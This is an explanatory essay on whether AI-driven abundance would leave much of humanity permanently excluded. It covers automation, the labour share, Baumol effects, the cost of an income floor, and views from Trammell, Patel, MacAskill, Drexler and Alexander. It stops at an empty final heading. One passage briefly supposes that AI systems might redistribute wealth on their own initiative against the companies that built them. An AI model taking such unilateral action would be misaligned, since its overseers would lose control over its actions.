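# Unequal access to AI-driven abundance: catastrophe or ordinary distributional problem?

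## What the question is and why AI raises it

Advanced artificial intelligence may make the world far richer without making everyone much richer. Economists and philosophers who take that prospect seriously disagree about how bad it would be. Some see it as an old distributional problem on a larger scale, which taxes, aid and growth can address as they have before. Others think that leaving much of humanity out of the gains would be one of the worst ways a civilisation could fail.

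Two imagined futures show the difference between a catastrophe and an ordinary distributional problem. In both, the average person in 2060 is ten times as rich as the average person today, and a few countries and families hold most of the wealth, so a statistician with figures for 2060 alone could not tell them apart. In the first future, a poor country adopts AI a decade or two late, and its incomes then grow faster than the leaders' until it catches up. A poor family can save, study or move, and its grandchildren live much as other people's do. In the second future, the same country and family are as far below the top in 2100 and 2200 as they were in 2060, and nothing they do changes that.

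Rafael Latham-Proença, a grantmaker at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, describes versions of both in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). In "the convergence", developing countries go through a difficult transition, then grow faster than the leading economies until the gap closes. In "the plateau", growth stays high everywhere, but incomes in developing countries remain at about a fifth of what they would have been if AI had reached firms there without delay.

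### AGI, the intelligence explosion and full automation

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do it. An insurer with AGI could hand over its claims, accounting and legal work. Companies and researchers use the term loosely. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels, as Wu Jiangfeng recounts in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026) ("When has AGI really arrived?"). After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that he gave no definition or test. According to Wu, the model at the time scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems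 but 41.4% on a test that resembles routine office work.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens to wages when computing power can do all economically valuable work. He finds that they converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, meaning what it could earn in its next best use. An accountant could then charge no more than it costs to have a machine do the same accounts.

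An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does AI research, so that progress speeds itself up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse put the growth of human research effort at about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of given ability gets about ten times more efficient annually while the computing power available for it grows 2.5-fold. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers do, its growth rate determines how fast total research effort grows. They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require total effort to grow about 600-fold in ten years, or roughly double every year. They think progress on that scale is more likely than not. They illustrate the pace by imagining the century from 1925 compressed into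 a decade, in which case the Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926 and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later.

Their estimate does not depend on AI improving its own software in a self-sustaining loop, and such a loop might not last. If the first AI systems to do AI research build successors that perform twice as well, but those successors achieve only a 1.5-fold gain in the next generation, progress will jump and then slow again. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said his colleague Tom Davidson thinks the odds of a self-sustaining loop are about even.

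Full automation goes further than AGI. It means that AI and robots can do all economically useful work, including physical work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel add that the machines must be plentiful as well as capable, and that some people may keep working, even for high pay. For example, a human violinist could still fill a hall. Full automation requires only that listeners regard machine-made music as a fairly close substitute, so that they do not shift their spending heavily towards the violinist as machine-made music becomes abundant.

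### Why machines have raised wages so far

Economists use "capital" to mean everything productive besides labour, such as tools, factories, software and buildings. Capital and labour are complements if more machines make workers more valuable, and substitutes if machines can replace workers without limit. Hammers and hands, for example, are complements. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so a rich person who keeps buying hammers earns less on each, while workers who can swing one earn more.

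Trammell and Patel make the same point with a desert where a few families own the few oases and live well by selling water. If they all keep digging, water becomes so plentiful that its price falls by more than the quantity rises, and the benefit passes to everyone who drinks. On the standard view, capital has behaved like this for centuries. The capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to asset owners, has moved between about 20% and 40% in developed countries.

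A robot that needs no operator breaks the pattern. The millionth such robot can still earn nearly as much as the first, because its output isn't limited by a shortage of workers. Owners can keep adding robots without bidding up wages, and their share of income rises towards 100%. Until now, the savings of the rich have also benefited people who have only their labour to sell, whether or not the rich intended it, but full automation would end that.

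How far this happens depends on whether human work remains a bottleneck. If some important goods still need people, demand for those people could soar, and labour's share of income could even rise. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that while human thinking remains essential to production, inequality rises at first and later falls back towards its old level. Once human thinking is no longer essential, growth speeds up and inequality rises. In the growth models that *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys, wages rise, stagnate or collapse depending on the assumptions. The bleak case therefore depends on machines no longer needing people, which has not yet been tested with current AI.

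### The Gini coefficient

Economists usually summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The calculation takes the average difference between the incomes of two people drawn at random and divides it by twice the mean income:

G = E|x − y| / 2μ

Here x and y are the two incomes, E is the average over all such pairs, and μ is the mean income. In a village where half the people have nothing and the other half share everything equally, the Gini is 0.5.

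Trammell and Patel put the Gini for American incomes before redistribution at 0.42, which means that two Americans picked at random differ, on average, by 84% of the mean income. The Gini for wealth is 0.75. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would also rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Actual asset holdings are more unequal than this scenario assumes. Poorer Americans who own anything mostly own a house, which contributes nothing to making chips or robots, and the Gini for shares in public companies is well over 0.9.

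The Gini coefficient is useful, but it misses much of what the dispute is about. It stays the same if every income rises tenfold, and it doesn't measure whether rich and poor families change places from one generation to the next.

### Abundance as a "grand challenge"

MacAskill and Moorhouse include abundance in a list of "grand challenges", developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a grand challenge is a broader notion than an existential risk, and that a development can qualify if society's handling of it shifts the expected value of the future by as little as 0.1%.

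Most of the list consists of dangers or hard problems of governance:

- takeover by AI systems
- highly destructive technologies, such as new bioweapons
- mechanisms that concentrate power
- mechanisms that lock in one group's values
- the treatment of AI agents and digital minds
- the governance of space
- competitive pressures that reward recklessness
- disruption of the way societies reason
- abundance
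- developments nobody has yet imagined

The challenge with AI-driven abundance is to secure its benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes. They think robotic labour could add much more, perhaps providing thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person who wanted them. Gains that large might also make leaders more willing to cooperate. But they warn that "radical and shared abundance isn't guaranteed". A few people could end up with most of the new wealth, or governments could prevent much of it through regulation, especially where entrenched interests oppose the growth.

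Unequal wealth also appears in their list under the concentration of power. There they describe an economy in which labour's share has shrunk, most income goes to the owners of capital and land, and people can no longer regain their relative influence by working hard. They thus count the same gap in wealth both as a benefit that some people miss and as a shift in who controls whom. Much of the disagreement over catastrophe is about which description fits.

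### Owning, using and having a say

A person or a nation can lack ownership of AI and its products, use of them, or a say over them. Ownership is already concentrated. According to Trammell and Patel, 42% of Americans held no stocks in 2022, and in 2023 the wealthiest 1% held 54% of the publicly traded stock owned by Americans. Many AI firms are not publicly traded. When Trammell and Patel wrote in December 2025, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's company xAI, but an American with an ordinary retirement account could not.

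Use has spread more widely. Latham-Proença has a friend in Benin who consults ChatGPT all the time, sometimes for advice on trading cryptocurrency. But data from Windows devices show that poorer countries generally lag behind in using such models. Quality of access may come to matter as much as access itself. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) raises the possibility that people without the best AI agents will find it harder to move up in society.

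The same paper shows how a country can use AI but have little control over it. It adopts a distinction between a "Compute North", whose governments have legal authority over AI chips and priority access to them, and a "Compute South", which has to rent them. A ministry in the Compute South may run excellent AI services, but a foreign government can tax its access to the chips or change the terms.

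A remedy for one of these lacks may not address the others. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas recommends something like a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund of the kind Alaska has, to give people a stake in capital's growing share. Such a fund would make citizens part-owners, but it would not by itself give them better AI tools or any control over what AI companies do.

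Exclusion within a country also differs from the exclusion of whole countries. A national government can tax the winners and pay everyone else, as long as it keeps the will and the tax base, but there is no world government to do the same between countries. Poor countries have mostly grown richer by importing equipment and know-how to put underused workers to better use, and full automation would make that harder. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes this as a shift from exploitation to exclusion, because past systems of extraction needed poor countries' labour, whereas an AGI economy might not need their labour, markets or political cooperation. This has not happened yet, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that AI supply chains still rely heavily on precarious data work in the Global South, while a few companies in the North capture the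 value.

National averages can mislead, because a country could catch up with richer ones on average while most of its people are no better off. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* predicts that elites in poor countries, who have capital and foreign connections, will remain part of the AI economy while the poorest people there drop out of it.

### What could turn inequality into catastrophe

Large inequalities are nothing new, so people who speak of catastrophe have to point to something that would make inequality from AI different. They mostly point to four features.

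Exclusion is permanent when the people excluded cannot reverse it by work, saving, politics or migration, and no later shock is likely to undo it.

**Loss of bargaining power.** People have bargaining power when they can obtain a share because others need their work, consent, vote or restraint. A strike works because the employer loses output, but in a fully automated factory nobody's absence would stop production.

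The size of the income gap could matter even if everyone lives comfortably. Someone with twice a neighbour's income lives much as the neighbour does, but someone with a million times as much might outbid whole countries for land or political influence.

If world output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today, so the people who controlled it could raise everyone else's living standards at little cost to themselves. But they might prefer not to share, and if they could also exclude others indefinitely, the low cost of sharing would not help the people excluded.

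Some writers reserve the term "existential catastrophe" for a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

People weigh these features in four different ways. Those who regard AI-driven exclusion as ordinary inequality expect gaps to open and then narrow, as they have after earlier technologies, and expect workers and voters to keep enough leverage to claim a share. A more optimistic group accepts that the gap may be enormous and that workers may lose their leverage, but thinks abundance makes sharing so cheap that a high minimum standard of living is likely anyway. Those who fear permanent exclusion, drawing much of their economics from Trammell and Patel, argue that once capital no longer needs labour, the early owners and their heirs can get permanently further ahead unless governments tax and redistribute on a scale that would require worldwide agreement. The fourth view, held by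 Latham-Proença, is that even a gap that eventually closes can be a welfare disaster, because billions of people would spend years several times poorer than they needed to be.

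## The view that this is ordinary inequality

People who regard inequality from AI as ordinary expect the gains to spread through the same three mechanisms as the gains from earlier technologies. Some work still needed people, so wages rose along with output. Competitors copied inventions, so customers got most of the value. Governments taxed the winners and supported people who lost out.

### The Baumol effect

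A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians earn far more now. The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s that orchestras compete for workers with industries where productivity is rising. If factories pay more, orchestras have to as well, or their players will leave. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it is the main reason to expect wages to rise with automation.

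Suppose 100 people either make goods in factories or look after the elderly, and customers want one unit of goods with each hour of care. At first an hour of work produces one unit of goods or one hour of care, so 50 people work in each sector. A unit of goods and an hour of care each sell for $20, and everyone earns $20 an hour.

Machines then raise factory productivity tenfold. If goods still sell for $20, an hour in a factory brings in $200, and competing employers bid the factory wage up to that level. Care homes have to match it, so care now costs $200 an hour, although nobody has become better at providing it. Factories need fewer people, and most of their workers move into care. Eventually the factories run with no workers, and competition among their owners pushes the price of goods down to a hundredth of the price of an hour's care.

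| Stage | People in factories | People in care | Hourly output | Goods that an hour's pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 units of goods, 50 hours of care | 1 unit |
| Factories ten times as productive | 9 | 91 | 91 units of goods, 91 hours of care | 10 units |
| Factories need no workers | 0 | 100 | 100 units of goods, 100 hours of care | 100 units |

By the end, care workers receive about 99% of all income and factory owners 1%. The result depends on customers wanting as much care as ever when goods are nearly free. If they were happy to have more goods and less care, the owners would receive a larger share.

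Care was half of the economy to begin with, so output has only doubled, however good the machines are. With fixed proportions like these, improving a sector that accounts for a share *s* of spending can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − *s*). The economist Charles Jones calls such bottlenecks "weak links". In slides for a reunion at Stanford (2026), he calculated that an infinite supply of software would make Americans only about 2% richer, because software is 2% of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. The American economy nevertheless kept growing at about 2% a year.

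Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built weak links into a growth model and fitted it to American data. A Princeton seminar summary (2026) gives the results for three scenarios. If some tasks are never automated, capital's share of income falls to zero, much as in the example. If the proportion of human tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share stays at around a third. If machines take over every task, labour's share falls to zero and income becomes infinite in about two centuries, though even then explosive growth takes decades to arrive.

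Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts the model's figures, in which output is only 4% higher by 2040, with the faster growth that most AI researchers and executives expect. Fitting a model to past data can't settle which is right, because machines since the 1950s have taken over some tasks while leaving people plenty of others to move to, whereas AGI would remove many weak links at about the same time. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that growth would accelerate once machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links.

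The example no longer holds if robots can also provide care. If an hour of robot care costs as much as 2.5 units of goods, human carers can't charge more than that, so an hour's pay buys 2.5 units instead of 100. That is still more than the one unit it bought at the start. But owners can keep adding robots, and once robots provide 99 hours of care for every hour that people provide, people receive only 1% of what customers spend on care. If an hour of robot care then becomes cheaper than a unit of goods, carers are worse off than before any automation. Restrepo finds that labour's share shrinks in a whole economy too, going to zero as a share of GDP, although people may still do some "supplementary" work that growth doesn't depend on.

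Some economists reply that people will keep a comparative advantage in something even if machines are better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by hiring the assistant, because her hours are scarce. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this reasoning fails when machines can do all of a person's work for less than it costs to keep that person alive. If the lawyer were an AI, the firm could run another copy of her instead of hiring the assistant. The Baumol argument therefore fails under full automation, except where customers insist on a human being.

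### Wages and labour's share so far

American pay is still rising, but more slowly than output. In the third quarter of 2026, real hourly compensation was 1.0% higher than a year earlier and output per hour was 2.1% higher, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Workers received 53.0% of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The other 47% can't be compared with the usual 20% to 40% range for capital's share, because it leaves out government and doesn't deduct for equipment that wears out.

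Most of the decline in labour's share of US national income happened before modern AI existed. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the consultancy economist Gregory Daco, who says that even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

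In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) found little sign of job losses across the economy, though AI may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported that by November he saw signs that AI was replacing labour in some sectors, "especially for younger, less-experienced workers".

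The labour share can fall without wages falling. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) examines how the two have diverged in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. In theory, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between workers and machines. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2.

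*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives two thresholds for the elasticity between AI and labour. Above 1, more AI reduces labour's share, but wages keep rising until the elasticity passes a second, higher threshold. With the paper's baseline numbers, 10% more AI reduces labour's share by about 1% and still raises wages. The American figures fit this pattern. So far they support the ordinary view on wages, but they offer less support for the assumption that labour's share always recovers.

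### What innovators keep and what users gain

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations in the decades after the Second World War. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains that his method is based on how prices and profits change when productivity improves. If innovators can keep the gains, their profits rise and prices barely fall, but if rivals copy them, prices fall and profits return to normal. He counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk as the innovators' reward. He estimated that innovators capture 7% of the value in the first year, and that their extra profit then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire and competitors catch up.

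On these figures, the inventor of a process that saves $100 million a year makes an extra $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and about $750,000 in the eleventh, while the full savings continue every year.

Nordhaus used the estimate to explain the dot-com bubble. The market value of computing, software and telecommunications firms rose by nearly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. He calculated that this rise would make sense if innovators could keep 90% of the value they were creating. At the share they had historically kept, the increase should have been about $400 billion.

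Early figures for generative AI also suggest that users get most of the value. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a random sum between $1 and $500. From the March 2026 answers, they estimated that the average user valued access at $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users, this comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Consumers worldwide paid about $14.2 billion for the tools in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the gain at $183 billion by July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March. For 2024, Collis calculated that 93% of the gains went to users.

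Users' valuations varied widely around the average. Half of the users in March would have given up their chatbots for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. If everyone had valued the tools at $11, the total would have been about $16 billion, close to what consumers paid. The comparison also leaves out what businesses pay for AI. The survey didn't measure harm to people whose work AI replaces, so a translator who values chatbots at $124.50 a month but loses $2,000 a month in fees to them would count as having gained.

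Users' large share also depends on rivals catching up. Barr describes one future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and another in which a few firms stay ahead because they have more data and computing power and can use their own AI to build the next model. If the inventor in the example kept half the savings at first and its profit then fell by only 5% a year, it would still make about $30 million in the eleventh year.

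A more basic problem with using Nordhaus's estimate to predict inequality is that it excludes normal returns on investment, which could make up nearly all income under full automation. Even if innovators kept just 2% of the value of AI and rivals copied every robot within months, the robots' owners would still collect almost all income. Competition would make goods cheap, though most of the customers with money to spend would be the owners. So under full automation, the argument still supports the claim that prices would be low, but it doesn't show that people without capital would have an income.

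### Albrecht's reply on capital and taxes

Trammell and Patel expect labour's share of income to go to zero, and argue that a global progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) disputes both points. Thomas Piketty is an economist who argued that capital tends to take a growing share of income unless something stops it.

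According to Albrecht, labour's share of income can reach zero in two ways. Machines might replace people perfectly in every task, so that firms dropped a worker as soon as a robot was 1% cheaper. Or people might keep earning something while capital grew without limit, until wages were a negligible part of income. He thinks Trammell and Patel mainly have the second route in mind, and that it requires more than they admit.

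Capital keeps growing only if each additional machine earns enough to be worth buying. The machine has to cover the return savers want for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, plus the value it loses. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because next year's model makes it obsolete. Each new machine would then need to return 33% a year, however many already existed. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70% or 80%.

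Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than it looks, though, because machines become obsolete when better or cheaper ones replace them. If next year's $1,000 robot does twice the work of this year's, it can clear the 33% hurdle more easily, provided the extra work is still worth something. That depends on whether human work remains a bottleneck, so this part of Albrecht's case relies on much the same assumption as the Baumol argument.

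Albrecht's second complaint is that Trammell and Patel jump from today's economy to one in which labour earns nothing. An economy could fall between the two, with capital receiving 50%, 60% or even 70% of income and people still earning wages. He argues that standard policies would work there, because governments could tax labour income and subsidise wages, and education would still raise earnings.

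A heavy tax on capital, by contrast, could hurt workers in that economy. Suppose savers insist on 5% a year after tax, and governments take half of all returns. Machines then have to earn 10% before tax, so investors stop building the ones that earn less. With fewer machines, workers produce less and their pay falls, while savers still get their 5%. The more easily firms can switch between machines and workers, the more the stock of machines shrinks. If every country imposed the tax, owners couldn't avoid it by moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

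Albrecht thinks the same problem would defeat a capital tax after full automation, but his argument is much weaker there. Savers in the example get their 5% back because machines become scarcer and each one earns more. Under full automation, the return on each robot barely depends on how many there are, so owners would bear the tax themselves, and workers would have little left in wages to lose. The tax would still slow growth, because savers would build fewer robots.

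Redistribution could survive full automation as long as governments could still collect taxes. They might not need to tax capital. Albrecht cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that they could tax consumption or land instead, and landowners can't avoid a land tax by producing less land.

His warning about capital taxes is stronger for the years before full automation. He asks readers to accept that labour's share of income will take at least two decades to reach zero. During that time, a heavy tax on capital would fall partly on people who still live on their wages.

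## The view that abundance makes sharing cheap

Some writers accept full automation but still expect most people to live well, because they think a very small share of the economy's output could then support everyone.

### What a high floor would cost

A floor is the lowest standard of living that anyone has under a given arrangement. If governments or donors guaranteed $100,000 a year to each of 8 billion people, this floor would cost $800 trillion a year. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports the International Monetary Fund's October forecast of just over $128 trillion for world output in 2026, slightly more than the $126.3 trillion in the IMF's April *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The floor would therefore cost about six and a quarter times current world output, which would give each person about $16,000 if divided equally.

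| World output compared with today | Output per year | Share needed for the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | $128 trillion | 625% |
| 10 times | $1,280 trillion | 62.5% |
| 100 times | $12,800 trillion | 6.25% |
| 1,000 times | $128,000 trillion | 0.625% |

These shares are somewhat high because they assume that nobody has any other income and ignore that $100,000 buys more in a poor country than in a rich one. If the aim is to give everyone what $100,000 buys in the United States, the cost of the floor should be compared with world output adjusted for local prices, which the IMF puts at $222.8 trillion. The floor then costs 3.6 times today's output.

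Even so, sharing is cheap only after enormous growth. At the 3.1% a year that the IMF expects for 2026, output would take about 150 years to grow a hundredfold, compared with about 18 years at 30%. If machines took over people's jobs while growth stayed near 3%, workers would lose their wages long before the world could easily afford this floor.

### Why rivals might settle for a share

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that leaders who knew how much they stood to gain from abundance might care far more about managing the transition well than about getting a slightly larger share. For example, a government might be able to cooperate and get 40% of a world economy 100 times today's size, or race ahead and get 60% of one that accidents and conflict had limited to 20 times today's size. Cooperating would give it 40 times the world's present output,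 compared with 12 times if it raced.

They add that as incomes rise, societies seem to invest more in safety, fight fewer wars and become more likely to democratise. They think this is because most people are risk-averse and will pay more to avoid catastrophic losses as they get richer. But the argument depends on incomes rising for most people, so it is less reassuring if a few owners capture the gains.

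The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, has a more detailed version of this view that he calls "Paretotopia". Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk Drexler gave in London in 2018, described futures that more or less everyone would strongly prefer to the present. Billionaires could stay on top and build starships, and he told the audience he was serious that the global poor, though still at the bottom, could have orbital spacecraft.

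Drexler starts with two parties that split a fixed stock of resources equally, so one can gain only if the other loses. If the stock grows by half and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had. But if the stock grows a thousandfold, the party left with 10% has 200 times as much as before.

That explains why the loser might tolerate a lopsided division, but not why the winner would hold back. For the winner, Drexler uses logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of resources is worth the same to the person who gets it. Strictly, this makes going from 50% to 90% of the total worth the same however large the total is. In a footnote to the 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he replies that people judge prospects from their present circumstances. Most would be much keener to double an income of $100,000 than a windfall of $100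 million.

He has a firmer argument in the risk of conflict. A simple calculation, which is not Drexler's own, shows how much work it does. Two countries start with equal resources, and the total will grow by a factor *G*. One country can accept half of the new total or try to take 90%, and if the attempt fails it is left with what it has today. Under logarithmic utility, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success *p* is high enough:

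p > log G / log(1.8 G)

The 1.8 is the ratio of 90% to 50%. If resources grow by half, a 41% chance of success justifies the attempt. If they grow a thousandfold, the country needs a 92% chance, because it would lose nearly everything it could have gained if it failed. Drexler adds in *AI Prospects* (2025) that the development of AI and its military uses are radically uncertain, which is a reason to doubt that any country could be so confident.

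The result depends on leaders seeing the whole expansion in advance. Drexler acknowledges that making a series of small decisions differs from making one decision about a transformation. Seventeen increases of 50% compound to a roughly thousandfold expansion, but a leader who looked only one step ahead would find a 41% chance good enough at every step.

It also depends on what leaders value. A leader who wanted to settle as many galaxies as possible might value each additional one equally, and would then attempt the grab if it had a 56% chance of success, even with thousandfold growth.

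Above all, the calculation assumes a rival who can fight back. If nobody can resist, the attempt is certain to succeed, so it is always worth making. The cooperation argument therefore gives a superpower reason to share with another superpower, but much less reason to share with a poor country or an unemployed clerk. The poor country and the clerk would have to rely on taxes or generosity.

### Scott Alexander on owning a moon

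The blogger Scott Alexander puts more weight on generosity. His January 2026 post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* mocks a fear among well-off people in Silicon Valley that they must get rich before AI takes over all work or join a "permanent underclass". Alexander sees a vast range of futures that end in annihilation, another that ends in plenty, and between them only a "tiny shoreline" on which a few oligarchs capture everything. He thinks his readers would be fine even there, because Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. At worst, Alexander says, each reader would own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

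Alexander does not explain there why capture by oligarchs should be so rare, but he gave some reasons in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an earlier reply to an essay by the writer Rudolf Laine. Laine argued that once AI does all work, including founding companies, nobody can rise through effort, and everyone's investments grow at the same rate, so the ranking of rich and poor stays fixed.

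Alexander gives eight reasons for doubting this, and calls one of them, government intervention, "pretty likely". If power over AI stays divided among several companies and institutions, no coalition may be strong enough to overthrow the state. Voters who reject wealth taxes today might then change their minds when faced with immortal plutocrats who no longer work. The taxes would have to make fortunes grow more slowly than the economy. If fortunes grew by 20% a year after tax and the economy by 30%, the plutocrats' share of wealth would halve in about nine years.

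He admits that most of his other reasons are more speculative, and he discounts some of them. Heirs might divide the great fortunes, but he expects some owners to keep theirs whole. Benevolent AI systems might level out wealth on their own initiative, but companies and governments have an interest in building AI that obeys them. He also notes that people could save. If returns reached a thousandfold a year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later. That would lift thrifty people from the bottom but open a huge gap between them and anyone born later.

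After readers objected to the moon essay, Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 415* that he had got the tone wrong, and restated his case with figures. If the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million. People with no savings could stay as well off as they are now if charity and government together redistributed 1% of wealth after hundredfold growth, or 0.0001% after millionfold growth. He expects this redistribution to happen because Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

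If the whole world shared the 1%, each person would get only $16,000 a year. That would transform life in a poor country, but it would be a steep pay cut for the Silicon Valley readers Alexander was addressing. To maintain those readers' standard of living, donors would have to favour Americans or give away considerably more than 1%.

Alexander also concedes that a great many workers in the first industries to be automated may have a very bad time, and that their savings may run out before the growth arrives. He regards coups by AI executives, rule by a tiny number of people and the gradual loss of human influence as serious concerns, but he sees them as threats to freedom and democracy rather than as reasons to expect personal poverty. His claim is a prediction about living standards, so someone who accepts it could still think the outcome a political catastrophe.

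### Who would want to give

Alexander's evidence that the rich will give is Amodei's pledge and the interest in charity that many others getting rich from AI have expressed. Pledges of 10% could pay for the $100,000 floor only if the people making them together received at least 62.5% of all income in an economy 100 times the size of today's, or 6.25% in one 1,000 times the size.

The number of owners matters too. Suppose 3,000 people, about as many as there are billionaires today, received all the income of the larger economy in equal shares. If 19 of them gave away everything they received, they could pay for the floor by themselves, and it's plausible that 19 would. But if one person controlled everything, the floor would depend on that person's character, and anyone with enough wealth to support billions of people could also use it to dominate them.

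Taxes would keep everyone else from having to depend on the character of the rich, as long as voters still controlled the state. Alexander recognizes this condition in his reply to Laine, where he suggests that a government should check whether AI models are instructed to obey it or their parent company when the two conflict.

Relying on donors also assumes that they will keep their wealth. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the idea that shares in AI companies will one day be tradable for moons and galaxies, because that idea assumes property rights will survive the arrival of vastly superhuman AI. If they do not, the owners will lose their fortunes and have nothing to give to everyone else.

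### Whether the gifts would reach people

The cost of the floor looks small partly because the calculation pools the whole world's economy, while tax revenue mostly stays in the country that collects it. Suppose only the American economy grew a hundredfold, from $32.64 trillion to $3,264 trillion. Paying the full floor to the roughly 7.65 billion people who live elsewhere would take 23% of American output. American voters would have to send abroad nearly as large a share of income as their government now redistributes, mostly to Americans. With thousandfold growth, the share would fall to 2.3%.

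Alexander comes closest to explaining why distant owners would look after people they don't need. There are some 3,000 billionaires, and the galaxy has 400 billion stars, so anyone who wanted to settle it would need colonists, and rulers of new worlds might compete for them by offering a better life. This helps only people who are wanted by some ruler and free to leave. Alexander also considers a future in which the poor left on Earth become "a rounding error" because plutocrats fill the galaxy with their own descendants or with people designed to order.

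MacAskill and Moorhouse put more trust in spreading the technology itself. They recommend distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties within and between countries. People with their own access to AI would depend less on gifts, although those in autocracies might benefit little.

Drexler hopes for policies that the American military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires could all accept and that would also make the rural poor well off. In his view, finding them still requires hard intellectual and diplomatic work. None of these authors explains how to help people whose own government would seize the money or keep it out.

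### Rivalry for rank and security

Owners might also hold on to their surplus because they want to stay ahead of one another. Alexander isn't much troubled by this. He concedes that it might be galling if a neighbour had a moon 20% bigger, but says people can seek many kinds of status besides wealth. In his reply to Laine, he adds that if the only scarce things left are prestige goods, such as old artefacts or land on Earth, unequal ownership of them seems fairly harmless. Many philosophers who think that what matters morally is whether people have enough would agree. But people also need land to live on, and if the rich bid up its price, someone given an income of $100,000 could afford plenty of robots and medicine but not the rent in their home town.

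Drexler accepts that abundance would only partly reduce the desire for status, and he calls the value people place on power over others "problematic". He is more hopeful about security. In 2018 he argued that weapons that protect their owner without threatening anyone else would offer a way out of arms races. His 2024 essay goes further, arguing that defences can be stable even when one side has far more resources, but it leaves the demonstration to later work. This matters because if a richer neighbour is a dangerous neighbour, countries will care about their share however much growth there is.

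MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to think relative shares would still matter. The first nation or company to claim the resources of space could dominate all the others without attacking them or making them poorer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also notes that if the United States began to pull decisively ahead, China might have an incentive to stop it by force while it still could.

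Rivalry of this kind can discourage giving even if it doesn't use up the whole surplus. Suppose two powers each produce half the output of a world economy 100 times today's. Each reinvests everything it doesn't give away, and an economy that gives nothing grows by 30% a year. If one of them pays for the whole world's floor, it gives up 12.5% of its output at the start. The cost then shrinks as a share of its growing economy, but the lost early investment leaves it permanently about 12.5% smaller than its rival. A government might accept that if it trusted its defences, but not if it feared attack. If the two split the cost, neither falls behind, which is one attraction of the deals that MacAskill and Moorhouse want rivals to make before either knows who will win.

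## The view that exclusion would become permanent

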